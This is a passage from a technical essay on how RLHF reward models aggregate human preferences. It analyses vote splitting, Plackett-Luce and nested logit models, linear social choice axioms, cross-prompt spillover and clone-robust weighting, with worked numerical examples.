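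The theory predicts a reversal of this kind. Suppose annotators choose the best of three GPT-4 responses and one GPT-3.5 response, and 60% of them favour GPT-4's responses. Each GPT-4 response then gets 20% of the choices, and the GPT-3.5 response gets 40%. A reward model that fits these shares predicts that the GPT-3.5 response would beat a GPT-4 response two thirds of the time, although it would win only 40% of direct comparisons.

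The experiment shows that the failure can occur in a trained reward model, not only in theory. The researchers had to specify how the simulated annotators chose, so the results are no evidence that people choose the same way. With one prompt and two language models, the division into types was also unusually clean. Responses from a single model differ in many ways, and annotators who agree about accuracy may disagree about tone.

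Xu and colleagues' paper dates from December 2023 and was presented at an ICML workshop in 2024. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, but the lack of human data matters more, because the failure comes from the loss and would affect responses from newer models in the same way. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a version with human annotators. The colour example in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* can't replace such a study, because its reversal comes from the Borda count rather than vote splitting.

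A simple human test would have one group of annotators compare a GPT-3.5 response with a GPT-4 response, and another group choose from the set of four. If 40% of the first group chose the GPT-3.5 response, the constant-ratio condition predicts that 2 in 11 of the second group (about 18%) would choose it, while the two-camp assumption predicts 40%. The second group should also rank the original two responses, to check whether the extra ones changed anyone's opinion.

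Language models would be poor substitutes for human annotators in this test. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) reports that the models' preferences shift considerably when researchers add or remove irrelevant alternatives. If a model judged the responses, it would be hard to tell vote splitting from the model's own inconsistency.

### Two methods that can fail with pairs

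Comparing only two responses at a time protects the reward model in Xu and colleagues' two-type setting, but they show that it doesn't protect every training method. They examine inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which both train the language model directly on the comparisons.

Inclusive learning uses the language model's probabilities in place of the reward scores. If 60% of people choose "dog" over "cat", training pushes the model to write "dog" 1.5 times as often as "cat". The method aims to make the model's output reflect the range of preferences in the population.

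Problems arise because some answers have more wordings than others. Suppose 60% also choose "dog" over "feline", and people are indifferent between "cat" and "feline". To fit every pair, the model must give "dog", "cat" and "feline" probabilities in the ratio 1.5 to 1 to 1, so it writes "dog" only 43% of the time. Most of its answers then name the animal that most people like less, even though it fits every comparison perfectly. Each further synonym for "cat" reduces the share of "dog" answers further.

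SLiC uses a loss that falls to zero once the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a set margin δ. When annotators disagree, the average loss for "dog" against "cat" is smallest when "dog", the majority's choice, leads by exactly δ, whether the majority is 51% or 90%. If we ignore the part of the loss that keeps the model close to its starting point, a margin of 0.5 makes "dog" about 1.65 times as likely as each of the other words, which gives it 45% of the total probability. A margin above ln 2 (about 0.69) would give it more than half, but with ten wordings for "cat" the margin would have to exceed 2.3.

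Standard RLHF can avoid this problem because it learns the reward first and then maximises it. If the starting model writes the three words equally often and β is 10, the 0.41 lead that the reward model gives "dog" raises its probability to about 97%. With weak tuning, the number of wordings still matters because the tuned model stays close to its starting probabilities.

### Full rankings and the Plackett-Luce model

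Annotators can also rank the whole set, which shows what they would have chosen if their favourite had been missing. The usual model for such data is the Plackett-Luce model, which, as *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) recounts, Luce and the statistician Robin Plackett introduced independently. It is the weighted model from Liu and colleagues' work on cycles, with weights of $e^r$, so a ranking is a series of softmax choices from a shrinking set:

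$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \cdots \succ y_K) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

If $e^r$ is 2 for A and 1 for both B and C, the ranking ABC has probability 2/4 × 1/2, or 25%.

Collecting full rankings fixes the problem in the bear-story example. With two funny stories and a sad one, 60% of annotators rank both funny stories above the sad one, and 40% put the sad one first. The best Plackett-Luce fit gives each funny story twice the value of the sad one, a lead of about 0.69 on a log scale. Annotators who like funny stories still split their first choices between the two, but they then choose the remaining funny story over the sad one, and the fit includes that choice too.

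The number of stories of each type still affects the result, but now in the other direction. In a set of two funny stories and one sad one, the funny type scores higher whenever more than 4/9 of annotators favour it, so 45% support is enough. Splitting the same rankings into pairs would raise the threshold to one half, so a developer who wants the majority's favourite type to score highest would do better with pairs here, although they contain less information.

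The extra information can also change the order when there are no types. The 23-annotator profile has a companion with the same pairwise counts (8 annotators rank ABC, 5 BCA, 4 CAB and 6 CBA), so the Bradley-Terry fit orders the stories C, B, A for both. Plackett-Luce gives C, B, A for the original profile but B, C, A for the companion, even though C has twice as many first places as B in the companion. With three responses, the Plackett-Luce fit depends heavily on how often annotators keep a response out of last place. In the companion, 4 annotators put B last and 8 put C last, and these numbers are reversed in the original.

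Several training methods use forms of Plackett-Luce. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) combines it with DPO and protects against errors in the rankings. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) extends ranked training to other measures of how far the tuned model has moved from its starting point. *STAIF* (2026), which teaches models to follow complex instructions, keeps only the first round, with one preferred response and several rejected ones, so it uses the same softmax loss that fails in Xu and colleagues' theorem.

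Whether independence of irrelevant alternatives fails in practice depends on where the labels come from. Two-camp vote splitting requires annotators who disagree about which type of response is better, so it cannot occur when a checklist or a single judge determines the preferred response. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) reports that many academic studies use a reward model to score several responses and keep only the best and the worst. Any distortion in such data comes from the reward model and the selection of pairs.

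The constant-ratio condition causes a different problem when annotators may refuse every response. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) adds a "reject all" option to the softmax, so that the scores also indicate whether a response is acceptable. Suppose half of annotators accept an answer. If the set contains two copies of it, the softmax predicts that two thirds will accept one of them. But people who disliked the first copy have no reason to accept the second, so a developer who relies on the prediction will overestimate how often a batch of similar responses contains an acceptable one.

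### Relaxing the constant-ratio condition

Tang and Feng describe a framework for training language models on best-of-several choices and partial rankings that can use many different models of choice. Besides the softmax, they use one based on the Mallows model, which starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. The loss in their variant is a smoothed count of the displayed responses that score higher than the one the annotator chose. They report that their methods consistently outperform competing ones on three open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

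This variant violates the constant-ratio condition. In its exact form, each displayed response that ranks above a given one multiplies that response's probability by a factor φ below 1. If φ is one half and A ranks just above B, A is twice as likely to be chosen as B. If C joins the set and ranks between them, A becomes four times as likely as B.

But dropping the condition does not by itself prevent vote splitting. For the two funny stories and the sad one, the exact Mallows loss is smallest when the sad story ranks first, because annotators choose it most often. The model has a single central ranking, so it cannot represent that the two funny stories share their supporters.

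Nested logit models do represent this. They sort the options into groups, or nests, and treat a choice as two steps, first a nest and then an option within it. The probability of choosing nest $g$ is proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_{y \in g} e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1.$$

When λ is 1, this is the ordinary softmax. As λ approaches 0, the options in a nest become interchangeable, and adding another equally good one doesn't raise the nest's total. If the two funny stories are in one nest and the sad story is in another, choice shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 imply that each funny story has a lead of ln 1.5 − λ ln 2 over the sad one. This lead is negative for the softmax, is positive when λ is below about 0.58, and approaches the correct 0.41 as λ approaches 0.

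Someone has to define the nests, though. *Why Customer Choice Models Matter* (2026), a survey of models for home delivery, describes one that puts premium and standard time slots in separate nests. When a slot is withdrawn, customers move mainly to other slots in the same nest. The retailer knows which slots are premium, but a developer has no list of which stories are funny, and stories that are alike in humour may differ in length. Pitis considers independence of irrelevant alternatives compelling for independent options but not for similar ones, and names RLHF with nested logit as an open direction.

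Mixture models assume several kinds of annotator instead of nests. Each kind has its own scores and satisfies the constant-ratio condition, but the population as a whole need not. If 60% of annotators score funny stories far higher and 40% score sad ones far higher, the mixture reproduces both the 60 to 40 split on pairs and the 30, 30, 40 split on the set of three. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) describes a population as a mixture of Plackett-Luce types.

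Fitting such mixtures to language models takes a lot of computation. *MoPLEx* (2026) notes that evaluating a mixture of $k$ types on $m$ responses takes $km$ full passes through a model at every iteration, so 3 types and 4 responses need 12. The method reduces the number of passes by computing a few "anchor" responses exactly and estimating the others from them. A mixture also gives the developer several scores per response. Averaging them into one brings back the problem of choosing an aggregation rule, though the choice is now visible.

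Some methods that borrow the name of these models address a different question. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, apply mixed logit, in which some quantity varies at random across choices, to DPO. Here that quantity is how strongly a difference in score affects the choice, and it is always positive. The model therefore assumes that everyone agrees which response is better and that only the reliability of their choices varies, so it can't represent the two camps in the bear-story example. Imai and colleagues train on pairs and report a gain of 11.2 points in overall performance for a small open model.

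### What pairs leave out

Pairwise comparisons avoid vote splitting, but developers often can't use them to determine which choice model is correct. If a funny story beats a sad one 60% of the time, every annotator may be unsure, or 60% of annotators may always prefer funny stories. Both populations produce the same pairwise results, but when the set has two funny stories and one sad one, the sad story is predicted to win 25% of the time in the first population and 40% in the second.

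*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related limit on pairwise data. Even with unlimited comparisons, no consistent estimator from a broad standard class can generally recover how much annotators' preferences vary. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes similar work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who recommend three-way feedback when the developer doesn't know each annotator's group.

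Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give the most precise result, for the correlated probit model. In this model, the values that a randomly chosen annotator places on the responses follow a joint normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the values vary together. For example, an annotator who loves one funny story tends to love another, so the values of the two stories are positively correlated. Each annotator picks the response they value most.

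If all the averages are equal, each response wins half of its pairwise comparisons whatever the correlations are, but correlations do affect choices among three. When the values of three responses are independent and equally variable, each response gets one third of the choices. As two of the values become almost perfectly correlated, the other response's share rises towards one half. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, whatever the averages are, infinitely many combinations of μ and Σ give the same pairwise results. They also prove that only one combination fits the choices from all sets of three, apart from changes of scale and origin that affect no choice.

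In one test, a model received a person's ranking of four items and predicted which of two other items that person preferred. On artificial data with equal averages and strong correlations, a probit model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time, while a probit model trained on pairs and an ordinary softmax model were each right about half the time.

On real rankings and ratings of films, jokes and sushi, the advantage nearly vanished. The best-of-three model did 2 percentage points better than the softmax on one sushi dataset and about as well on the rest. The probit model trained on pairs did 1 to 5 points worse than the softmax on every dataset, so a more flexible model can do worse when the data can't determine its extra parameters. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute the small gain to the strong average preferences in these datasets. None of the datasets contains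 responses from a language model.

The number of three-way choices needed is another obstacle. It grows roughly with $n^2$ for $n$ items, because every pair of items has to appear together many times. Collecting that many choices is manageable for a sushi menu but not for responses that a model writes only once. A developer would have to predict the correlations from features of the text, which the theorem doesn't cover.

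Recording who gave each label is a cheaper way to get the same information. An annotator who prefers the funny story in all nine comparisons probably doesn't have just a 60% chance of choosing it each time. On the artificial data, a method that learned each person's tastes from their own ratings was right 78% of the time, almost as often as the best-of-three model. Learning tastes this way takes many judgments from each person, so a developer would have to give the same annotators many similar prompts instead of spreading the work as widely as possible.

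## One reward model for many prompts

A reward model uses the same parameters to score responses to every prompt, so it can score responses to prompts that nobody has labelled. Because the parameters are shared, labels on one prompt can also reverse the model's ranking of two responses to another prompt, even though annotators never compare responses across prompts.

### A single weight for length

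Suppose a reward model uses only one feature, the length of a response:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot \text{length}(y).$$

Prompt 1 asks for the bear story, and 60% of annotators prefer the longer of two stories. Prompt 2 asks for the boiling point of water, and 10% prefer the longer of two answers. The developer collects equally many comparisons on each prompt, and the two responses differ by one unit of length both times. The model therefore predicts the same probability, σ(w), that the longer response wins on either prompt. Across all the comparisons, the longer response wins 35% of the time, so the average loss is

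$$-0.35\log\sigma(w) - 0.65\log\sigma(-w).$$

This is smallest when σ(w) is 0.35, which gives a weight of ln(0.35/0.65), or about −0.62.

The fitted model matches the average but is wrong on both prompts. On prompt 1 it scores the shorter story higher, although the majority preferred the longer one. With β at 10, tuning against this model would multiply the odds of the shorter story over the longer one by about 490, while tuning against a reward model fitted to prompt 1 alone would multiply the odds of the longer story over the shorter one by about 58.

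Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. When the length differences are equal, the longer story scores higher only if prompt 1 has more than four times as many comparisons as prompt 2. If the prompts have equal numbers of comparisons instead, the length difference between the stories must be more than four times that between the answers for the longer story to score higher.

### Answers that could never have been chosen

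Suppose annotators change their minds about the boiling point, and half of them now prefer the longer answer. The overall share preferring the longer response rises to 55%, so the longer bear story scores higher, even though nobody has changed their mind about the stories. With the two stories as the candidate set, this violates independence of infeasible alternatives. It also violates pairwise independence.

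If a bear story is missing from one batch, the model could still write it in the next. But an answer about boiling water could never have been a sensible choice for the bear prompt, so that answer is much more like Abraham Lincoln in the example about the 2000 election.

The two kinds of missing response also affect the scores differently. Story C affects the order of A and B through its comparisons with them, even if every response has a free score. No comparisons connect the bear prompt with the boiling-point prompt, so with free scores the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each prompt, which the developer can minimise independently. Changing the labels on prompt 2 then has no effect on prompt 1, so the spillover comes entirely from the shared parameters.

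Dai and Fleisig assume that people can meaningfully compare any two prompt-response pairs, but the labels don't determine how scores compare across prompts. If each response's score can be set independently, a developer could add 5 to the score of every bear story without changing the loss.

### Giving each prompt its own weight

The developer could fit a separate length weight for each prompt. With weights of about 0.41 for prompt 1 and −2.20 for prompt 2, the model would correctly predict 60% for prompt 1 and 10% for prompt 2. But it would have no weight for a third prompt until annotators had labelled some responses to it, so it couldn't generalise to new prompts. Halpern and colleagues say a preference model has to do this, and also has to generalise to new responses and to people who gave no labels.

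A compromise is to let the weight depend on the kind of prompt. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses features that describe a prompt and a response together. With such features, the length of a story and the length of a factual answer can be separate features. Labels on the bear story would help to score a story about a fox, and labels on the boiling point would not affect the score of either story.

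Someone still has to decide which prompts to group together, or the model has to learn the grouping. Annotators may want a bedtime story to be long but a story in a greeting card to be short. Using one weight for all stories then causes the same problem on a smaller scale. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) acknowledges that preferences depend on the question and that developers can't list every context. It therefore assumes that each person's preferences follow a linear function of features a language model computes from the text.

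### Linear social choice

The authors of that assumption's best-known analysis call it linear social choice. Ge, Halpern and colleagues, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, describe each prompt-response pair by a list of features $\mathbf{x}$. The reward is a weighted sum,

$$r_\theta(\mathbf{x}) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \cdots + \theta_d x_d.$$

Each annotator ranks the responses using private weights. The aggregation rule has to combine these rankings into one that a single set of weights can also produce.

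This requirement rules out many rankings. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives an example with three responses whose only feature has the values 0, 1 and 2. If the feature is length, a linear reward can rank the responses from longest to shortest or from shortest to longest. It cannot produce the other four rankings, including those that put the medium-length response first.

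Ge and colleagues test rules against two conditions. Pareto optimality, familiar from Arrow's theorem, requires a rule to respect unanimous preferences. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to reproduce the majority's order on every pair whenever some linear reward can do so. They prove that fitting a linear reward fails both conditions for a broad class of convex losses, including the Bradley-Terry loss. The failures occur even if every annotator ranks every response, so the unequal comparison counts that distort an unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit aren't the cause.

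The proof starts with three responses. Suppose their features are length and humour, measured from some baseline.

| Response | Length | Humour | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two thirds of annotators value length and humour equally, so they rank the responses XYZ. The other third want only brevity and rank them ZYX. Annotators therefore split two to one on every pair. Fitted alone, each pair would have a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. Three scores can't all be 0.69 apart, so the fitted scores are evenly spaced, with a gap of 0.47 between neighbours. These scores are proportional to length, and the fitted reward gives humour no weight.

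Another response, Z′, is slightly shorter than Z, and its gain in humour is twice its loss in length. The larger group prefers Z′ because it values the extra humour more than the lost length, and the smaller group prefers Z′ because it is shorter. But the fitted reward counts only length, so it scores Z′ below Z.

The full proof also adds near-copies of X and Y, which keeps the three original comparisons in balance. The features of each copy are so close to the original's that comparisons between the two barely affect the fit. The weights therefore stay near 0.47 and 0, and the fitted reward contradicts the unanimous preference for Z′. Majority consistency fails too, since two thirds of annotators share one ranking and a linear reward can produce it. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the published proof gives one group incorrect weights, but the error is easy to fix and the theorem still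 holds.

The same thing can happen across prompts. Suppose X, Y and Z are responses to one prompt. A second prompt has two responses, and everyone prefers the one that is 0.1 units shorter and 0.2 units funnier. If annotators compare each pair on the first prompt ten times as often as the pair on the second, the fitted weights are about 0.41 for length and 0.11 for humour, so the response everyone prefers scores 0.02 lower than the other. This reversal comes from fitting one set of weights to annotators who disagree on the first prompt. A missing feature can't explain it, because length and humour describe every annotator's preferences exactly.

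### A rule built on majority comparisons

Ge and colleagues prove that a loss based on majority labels instead of split votes satisfies majority consistency. They also prove that no linear rule using only the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality. The second proof uses a majority ranking that no linear reward can produce. Any linear reward must therefore reverse a majority somewhere, and the labels don't record whether that majority was narrow or unanimous. When scores are free instead of linear, the Copeland rule satisfies both conditions.

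An alternative method, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, first requires the reward to respect every unanimous preference. It then gives first place to the response that beats the most others by majority vote, among those that some such reward could rank first. It fills each later place in the same way, keeping the places already filled. The method satisfies Pareto optimality and majority consistency. It also ranks first any response that a majority of annotators rank first, and never demotes the winner because an annotator has moved it up.

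These guarantees don't include independence, because the number of majority wins still depends on which responses are in the set. Using the rule on many prompts is also difficult because annotators supply no majority comparisons between prompts. If the developer counts only wins within each prompt, a response from a set of nine can win eight comparisons, while a response from a pair can win only one. The rule would then rank the winner from the larger set first, which would give its prompt priority in setting the shared weights. The developer would need to adjust the counts to prevent this.

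Ge and colleagues present their results as theoretical and don't claim to outperform existing training methods. Their rule can work without complete rankings, but it needs the majority's choice and any unanimous preferences, which a dataset with one label per pair can't supply.

### Larger reward models and better-chosen comparisons

Real reward models are much more flexible than a weighted sum of two features. But in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that both conditions can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even if the annotators' preferences are linear. Their counterexample needs 4 responses for degree 1, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters have a suitable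 upper limit.

A more flexible model can therefore handle a particular small counterexample, but a larger set of responses may contain a new one. The theorems don't show how often this happens in text, since the proofs depend on very precisely placed responses. The theorems also don't cover a large language model that learns its features during training.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failures by comparing the size of the weights to a limited budget. When annotators disagree, training penalises very large weights because they produce confident predictions that some labels contradict. Comparisons that are common, or whose responses differ greatly, have more influence on how this budget is used. In the example with X, Y and Z, those comparisons mostly involve length, so a small difference in humour has too little effect even though annotators agree on it.

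This suggests choosing the comparisons differently. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality, under further assumptions, if the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction of feature space and all have the same size. Majority consistency can still fail. Dong and colleagues credit Hollender and Kraiczy with securing both Pareto optimality and majority consistency by reweighting the loss, but the current version of the paper contains a proof only for Pareto optimality. The requirement would be hard to meet exactly with real text, because a developer can't easily ask a model for two responses that differ by a set amount in one of several hundred learned features. Balancing the most obvious features, such as length, is more practical, but the theorem doesn't establish how much balance is enough.

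### When richer features expose disagreement

Dong and colleagues study what happens as the features become more detailed. They compare a reward model's loss with the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve, and split the difference into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features that can't distinguish responses that annotators treat differently. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the features capture but that don't fit one score per response.

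In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 2/3. With only one feature, the model can't distinguish two of the responses and must give them the same score. With both features, it can distinguish all three, but no scores can fit the cycle. In both cases, the best model gives all three responses equal scores, with an excess loss of about 0.057 per comparison. The extra feature only moves the loss from one part to the other.

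Dong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic preferences, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot conversations. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions, so they conclude that richer features can make a reward model worse.

That conclusion needs some care. If each new representation keeps all the old features, and the model can assign any score to responses it can distinguish, the lowest achievable loss can't rise, because the model can still give the same scores as before. An increase in the total must therefore have another cause, such as imperfect fitting or restrictions on the scores.

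Richer features can remove conflicts between prompts, but not a cycle among responses to one prompt. In the length example, the model can distinguish the two responses to each prompt, so the embedding loss is zero by Dong and colleagues' formula. The excess loss of about 0.15 per comparison is all agreement cost, even though two responses can't form a cycle. Adding a feature that separates stories from factual questions eliminates this excess loss.

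### The price of satisfying the conditions

Nasipuri and colleagues measure how far a linear reward has to bend to satisfy the conditions. They add a separate correction to each response's score,

$$r(c) = \langle \theta, \mathbf{x}_c \rangle + \varepsilon_c,$$

and find the smallest total correction that respects every unanimous preference and, unless there is a cycle, every majority preference. If the majorities form a cycle, they drop enough of them to break it. For the responses with lengths 0, 1 and 2, a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 to the medium response put that response first.

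A new response has no correction, so only the weights are useful after training. A second version of the method therefore adds a penalty for each comparison that the weights alone predict incorrectly. Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model on a political or social question. In each trial they combined 500 questions (2,000 statements) and fitted one reward with 768 features.

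| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed | All reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| With the added penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The Bradley-Terry figures combine two effects. One is that even free scores can reverse a majority, because they follow the Borda count. The other is the restriction to one linear reward for 500 questions. Free scores never reverse a unanimous preference when rankings are complete, and everyone in a group ranked all four statements. So if the fitting procedure found the minimum, the 2.24% is due to the restriction.

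The improvement is large, but Nasipuri and colleagues measure it on the same preferences they used to fit the rewards. Three comparisons between neighbouring statements determine each ranking of four, so the 500 questions provide about 1,500 comparisons for fitting 768 weights. With so few comparisons per weight, the model may fit these questions closely and still do poorly on new ones. Testing it on new questions would show whether the method learns people's preferences better than the Bradley-Terry loss or just memorises more of them.

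### Different annotators for different prompts

In that dataset, a different group of people may have ranked the statements on each question. The same is true of most preference data, so preferences may differ between two prompts because different people judged the responses.

Suppose some people always prefer longer responses and others always prefer shorter ones, whatever the prompt. The panel for the bear story happens to contain 60% who prefer longer responses, and the panel for the boiling point contains 10%. The labels are the same as in the length example, but if the two panels together represent the users, the shared weight is now correct.

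| Why the labels differ | Users who prefer the longer bear story | Users who prefer the longer boiling-point answer | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want different lengths for different prompts | 60% | 10% | Separate weights |
| The panels contain different people | 35% | 35% | One shared weight |

Panels can differ this much by chance. If 35% of users prefer longer responses, a random panel of ten has about a 9% chance of including six or more of them, and about a 9% chance of including one or none. A dataset with thousands of prompts would include many panels of both kinds.

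Developers can distinguish the two explanations by having the same people label both prompts, or by assigning large panels at random. Developers sometimes choose different panels on purpose, such as doctors for medical answers. Shared weights may then apply the doctors' preference for cautious wording to stories about bears. Giving each panel its own weights would prevent this, but it would also stop the doctors' labels from improving answers to health questions that other annotators judge.

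Wojtowicz and colleagues define the training data as a joint distribution over people and queries, so their model accounts for which annotators label which queries. In one idealised case, pooled training has the same expected effect on people's welfare as choosing an annotator at random and following that person's preferences on every query. This requires each annotator to supply the same share of the labels on every query. Otherwise, some people have more influence over stories and others over factual questions, perhaps without anyone having chosen this.

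They also examine a method that holds a separate vote on each query. The developer first estimates each person's weights from all of that person's labels. For each choice between two responses, the developer uses these weights to predict how each person would vote, and the predicted votes decide only that choice. In the example with length and humour, both groups would vote for the funnier response on the second prompt, and their disagreement on the first prompt wouldn't affect the result. Under the method's assumptions, nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

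This approach uses labels from other prompts to learn what each person wants, but a conflict on one prompt doesn't determine the choice on another. It needs enough labels from each person to estimate their weights, and features that can represent someone who likes long stories but short factual answers. With three or more responses, the votes can form a cycle, so the method doesn't always produce the single score that standard RLHF uses.

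### When spillover is useful

The best argument for sharing parameters is that most prompts have few labels or none. Suppose each prompt has one labelled pair, and some prompts resemble the bear story while the rest resemble the boiling-point question. With separate weights, the model repeats the label, which matches the majority 60% of the time on stories and 90% of the time on factual questions. With the shared weight, the model favours the shorter response on every prompt, which matches the majority on all the factual questions but none of the stories. The shared weight matches the majority more often overall if fewer than one prompt in seven resembles the bear story. On prompts without labels, separate weights give no prediction.

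On this view, the opinions about boiling water are evidence about what people want, just as comparisons with C can be evidence about A and B when few annotators have compared A with B directly.

The best argument on the other side is that the reversal in the length example remains even with unlimited labels. Once the developer knows that 60% of users prefer the longer story, labels about boiling water add no information about that preference, yet they still determine which story scores higher. The same is true when everyone prefers the funnier response and the model scores it lower. These are errors of aggregation, because the model has enough evidence about the pair but its restricted form prevents it from using that evidence. *Differential Voting* (2026) states more generally that a loss can implement a voting rule only among the rankings the model can produce.

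Each argument holds for a different amount of data. With three labels per prompt instead of one, the shared weight does better on labelled prompts only if fewer than about one prompt in 24 resembles the bear story. A developer could therefore add labels to a few story prompts and retrain the reward model with and without the factual prompts. If the factual prompts stop reversing the order of the stories as labels are added, they were making up for a shortage of story labels. If the reversals continue even with many story labels from a representative panel, the model needs better features or a different way of combining the judgments.

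## Near-duplicate responses and methods meant to resist them

Better features can keep labels about boiling water from affecting bear stories, but they don't change which bear stories the model writes. If the model writes the same story five times in slightly different words, that story takes up five places in the candidate set. Clone independence requires that adding a near-copy of one response does not change the result for the others.

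Halpern and colleagues explain that sampled text contains many near-copies because a language model puts most of its probability on a few kinds of answer, and separate samples of the same kind often differ only in wording, order or length. The number of versions of an answer that annotators see therefore depends as much on sampling and filtering as on anyone's preferences.

### What copies do to familiar rules

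Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a group choosing a restaurant, where 52% prefer option A to option B. If A is replaced by two nearly identical options that each get 26% of the votes, B wins under plurality with 48%.

The economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced the formal condition in 1987. Options form a group of clones if no voter ranks an outside option between any two of them. The condition requires that removing one clone not affect whether any outside option wins, or whether some member of the group wins. Instant runoff satisfies this condition if voters rank the options without ties. In the restaurant example, it eliminates one of the two copies and passes its 26% to the other, which then wins with 52%. Ranked pairs also satisfies the condition, but plurality, Borda and Copeland don't.

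Clone independence is much weaker than a ban on all effects of third options. In the 23-annotator profile, some annotators rank a third story between any given two, so no two stories are clones and the condition does not apply. Removing a losing story changes the winner under both instant runoff and ranked pairs, although both are clone independent. The condition also does not cover cases where annotators change their minds about a response already in the set.

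Copies hurt their original under plurality, as in the restaurant example, but they can help it under Borda. In the earlier example with 12 ABC annotators and 11 BCA annotators, everyone ranks C directly below B, so C is a clone of B. B beats A in the Borda count only because C is included.

Copies can also affect Borda when annotators have no preference between a copy and its original, although the copy then changes only the comparison distribution. In the 23-annotator profile, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks C first when the three stories have equal shares. Adding an exact copy of B raises B's combined share to one half and puts B first. Adding a copy of C also puts B first, because B does well against C. Adding a copy of A leaves the order unchanged.

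### Measuring closeness

Tideman's definition is too strict for sampled text, because two paraphrases no longer count as clones if one annotator in 23 ranks another story between them. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, therefore define approximate clones by distance. They represent each response as a point in space, such as the list of numbers an embedding model produces from its text. They assume that every annotator values nearby responses similarly, so annotators choose between two close copies almost at random.

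A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for every candidate set and every tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ and gives the new response a score within δ of the score of the response it nearly copies. The condition covers every score, not just the winner's.

The standard Bradley-Terry fit fails this test even with unlimited labels. In the proof, 40% of annotators rank the responses *a, b, c*, 30% rank them *c, a, b* and 30% rank them *b, c, a*, and each annotator chooses with Bradley-Terry noise. In the pooled comparisons, *a* beats *b* 64% of the time, *b* beats *c* 64% of the time and *c* beats *a* 55% of the time. The fit ranks *a* first when all three responses are equally common, but adding an exact copy of *c* makes it rank *b* first.

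A developer could merge exact copies before training, but merging near-copies requires a similarity cut-off. A response just similar enough to be merged would add nothing to the count, while a slightly less similar one would count in full, so a tiny difference in wording could still cause a jump in the scores.

### Giving crowded responses less weight

Procaccia and colleagues avoid the cut-off by weighting each response according to how isolated it is. They choose a space *S* of possible responses and assign every point in it to the nearest sampled response. The weight $w(y)$ is the fraction of *S* assigned to response $y$.

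In one of their examples, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the samples are at three of its corners.

| Sample | Weight before the copy | Weight after the copy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), a near-copy of (1, 1) | – | 0.395 |

Most of the copy's weight comes from the original. Together they have a weight of 0.42, slightly more than the 0.375 the original had alone, and the increase shrinks as the copy gets closer to the original.

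The weighted loss is

$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2.$$

This is the usual loss with the weights in place of the comparison distribution, plus a penalty that keeps the scores finite. Procaccia and colleagues prove that it ranks responses by their weighted win rate, $\sum_z w(z)P(y \succ z)$. This is still a kind of Borda score, but each opponent counts according to the region it represents instead of how often the model generates it.

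The proof that this method is robust changes the original problem into the new one in three steps.

1. It gives the original responses their new weights, with the copy's weight credited to its original. A close copy takes little weight from other responses, so the scores barely move.
2. It splits the original into two responses with identical win rates. This changes no scores, because the two together have the same effect on every other response as before.
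3. It replaces the copy's borrowed win rates with its true ones. These are almost the same, since annotators value the two responses similarly.

In the first and third steps, the scores change by an amount at most proportional to the square root of ε. The bound also depends on the candidate set, so a distance that is small enough for one set may be too large for another. Halpern and colleagues restate the condition with a single distance that works for every set, which is more than the original proof establishes.

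The order of A and B can still depend on C, because the guarantee covers only repeated responses. If the three bear stories are equally far apart, each has a weight of one third, and the weighted fit ranks them C, B, A. Copying B no longer changes that order, but removing C still puts A above B.

### Descriptions of Paris

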